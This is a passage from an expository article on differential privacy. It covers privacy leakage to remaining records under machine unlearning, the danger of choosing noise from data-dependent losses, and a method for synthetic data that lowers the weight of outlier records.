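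People who learn from a disclosed loss that they are highly exposed are probably the most likely to ask the data holder to delete their records. Yu and colleagues warn that groups with high losses may send more deletion requests than others, which could further weaken the protection of the members who stay.

Later work examined how machine unlearning affects the privacy of people whose data remain. If the data holder instead retrained privately on the remaining data, differential privacy would still protect these people, although the second model's privacy loss would add to the first's. Many unlearning methods have no such guarantee.

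In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested approximate unlearning methods on models that were differentially private before the deletion. They required that the success of an attack on any remaining record stay within the limit set by the original epsilon. Most of the methods failed to protect people satisfactorily, and some increased the risk for people who had not asked for deletion.

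An attacker who can compare the models from before and after a deletion has a further advantage. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) used differences between the two models' predictions to attack the records that remained. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) measured the onion effect across the whole remaining dataset for five unlearning methods. An existing attack became more accurate on the remaining records after the deletion, and a new attack that used both models was up to 12 per cent more accurate still.

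### When the loss determines the noise

Wang warns data holders against using less noise after seeing that most people have small losses. The noise would then depend on the data, so the algorithm would be a different one with different per-instance losses.

Suppose the data holder in the running example wants nobody in the data to have a loss above 1, and so sets the standard deviation of the noise to the largest shift that any one person causes. With 10, 40 and 90 in the data, the largest shift is 50. The person with 40 doesn't shift the maximum at all, so their loss appears to be 0. But if they left, the person with 90 would shift the maximum by 80, and the data holder would use a standard deviation of 80.

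The true maximum is 90 in both cases, but the noise differs. An output of 290 would be about 80 times as likely without the person whose value is 40 as with them. Outputs further from 90 are even stronger evidence, and the Rényi loss at order 2 is infinite. If the data holder also announces the noise level, which analysts need to interpret the result, an attacker who knows the other two values can tell whether the person is in the data. Protivash and colleagues used the same weakness of noise scaled to the local sensitivity to reconstruct a whole dataset.

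A data holder can still act on measured losses if the accounting covers the whole process. According to Thudi and colleagues, this requires bounding how much one record can change the measurement and how much the measurement can change the final algorithm. Feldman and Zrnic's filter and Wang's AdaOPS both let the analysis adapt to the data while keeping the ordinary differential privacy guarantee.

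### Giving outliers more protection

*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, from February 2026, applies the same idea as AdaOPS, choosing settings from noisy estimates, to artificial records that imitate a real dataset. Its example is a hospital that publishes synthetic patient data. A young patient from a small region with a rare genetic condition may be the only one with that combination, and an attacker could look for a close match. The usual way to use individual losses is to extract more from the records that lose little. This method instead reduces the influence of the records that are easiest to attack. It has three steps:

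1. The data holder spends a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy counts of how common each value of each attribute is, and gives a high score to records that combine rare values.
2. Each record receives a weight of at most 1. The weight falls quickly once the score is above a threshold, which is the 90th percentile of the scores.
3. The data holder computes weighted statistics with the rest of the budget, adds Gaussian noise, and generates the synthetic records from them.

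A record with a weight of w can change the statistics by at most w times as much as an ordinary record, so the bound on its loss from the statistics is w times as large. If the total epsilon is 4, an ordinary record has a bound of 0.4 for the scoring and 3.6 for the statistics. A record with a weight of 0.1 has a bound of 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76, and no record's bound can fall below the 0.4 for the scoring. The noise doesn't have to increase, because the ordinary records still determine the worst case.

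The gains in the tests were small. On simulated data with 2 per cent artificial outliers and an epsilon of 4, the attack's advantage on the most unusual tenth of the records fell from 0.760 to 0.728. Assigning the same weights to records at random worked less well, so the targeting helped. On real data, protection improved modestly for a breast cancer dataset at higher epsilons, but not consistently for census or credit records. This is probably because the scores are based on one attribute at a time, whereas an attacker can exploit unusual combinations of common values.

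The epsilon also doesn't cover the choice of weighting strength, which was chosen in the experiments by checking accuracy on held-out real records. A real data holder would have to fix this strength in advance or choose it with a differentially private method. The threshold has the same problem if the data holder computes the percentile from the actual records, because one person's record can then change other people's weights.

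Even with complete accounting, giving outliers, who often belong to minorities, a lower weight protects them better but makes the synthetic data less accurate for them. The method's developers recommend treating the strength of the weighting as a policy choice and reporting accuracy separately for each group. A hospital that uses the method better protects a patient with a rare condition, but researchers who study that condition get worse data.
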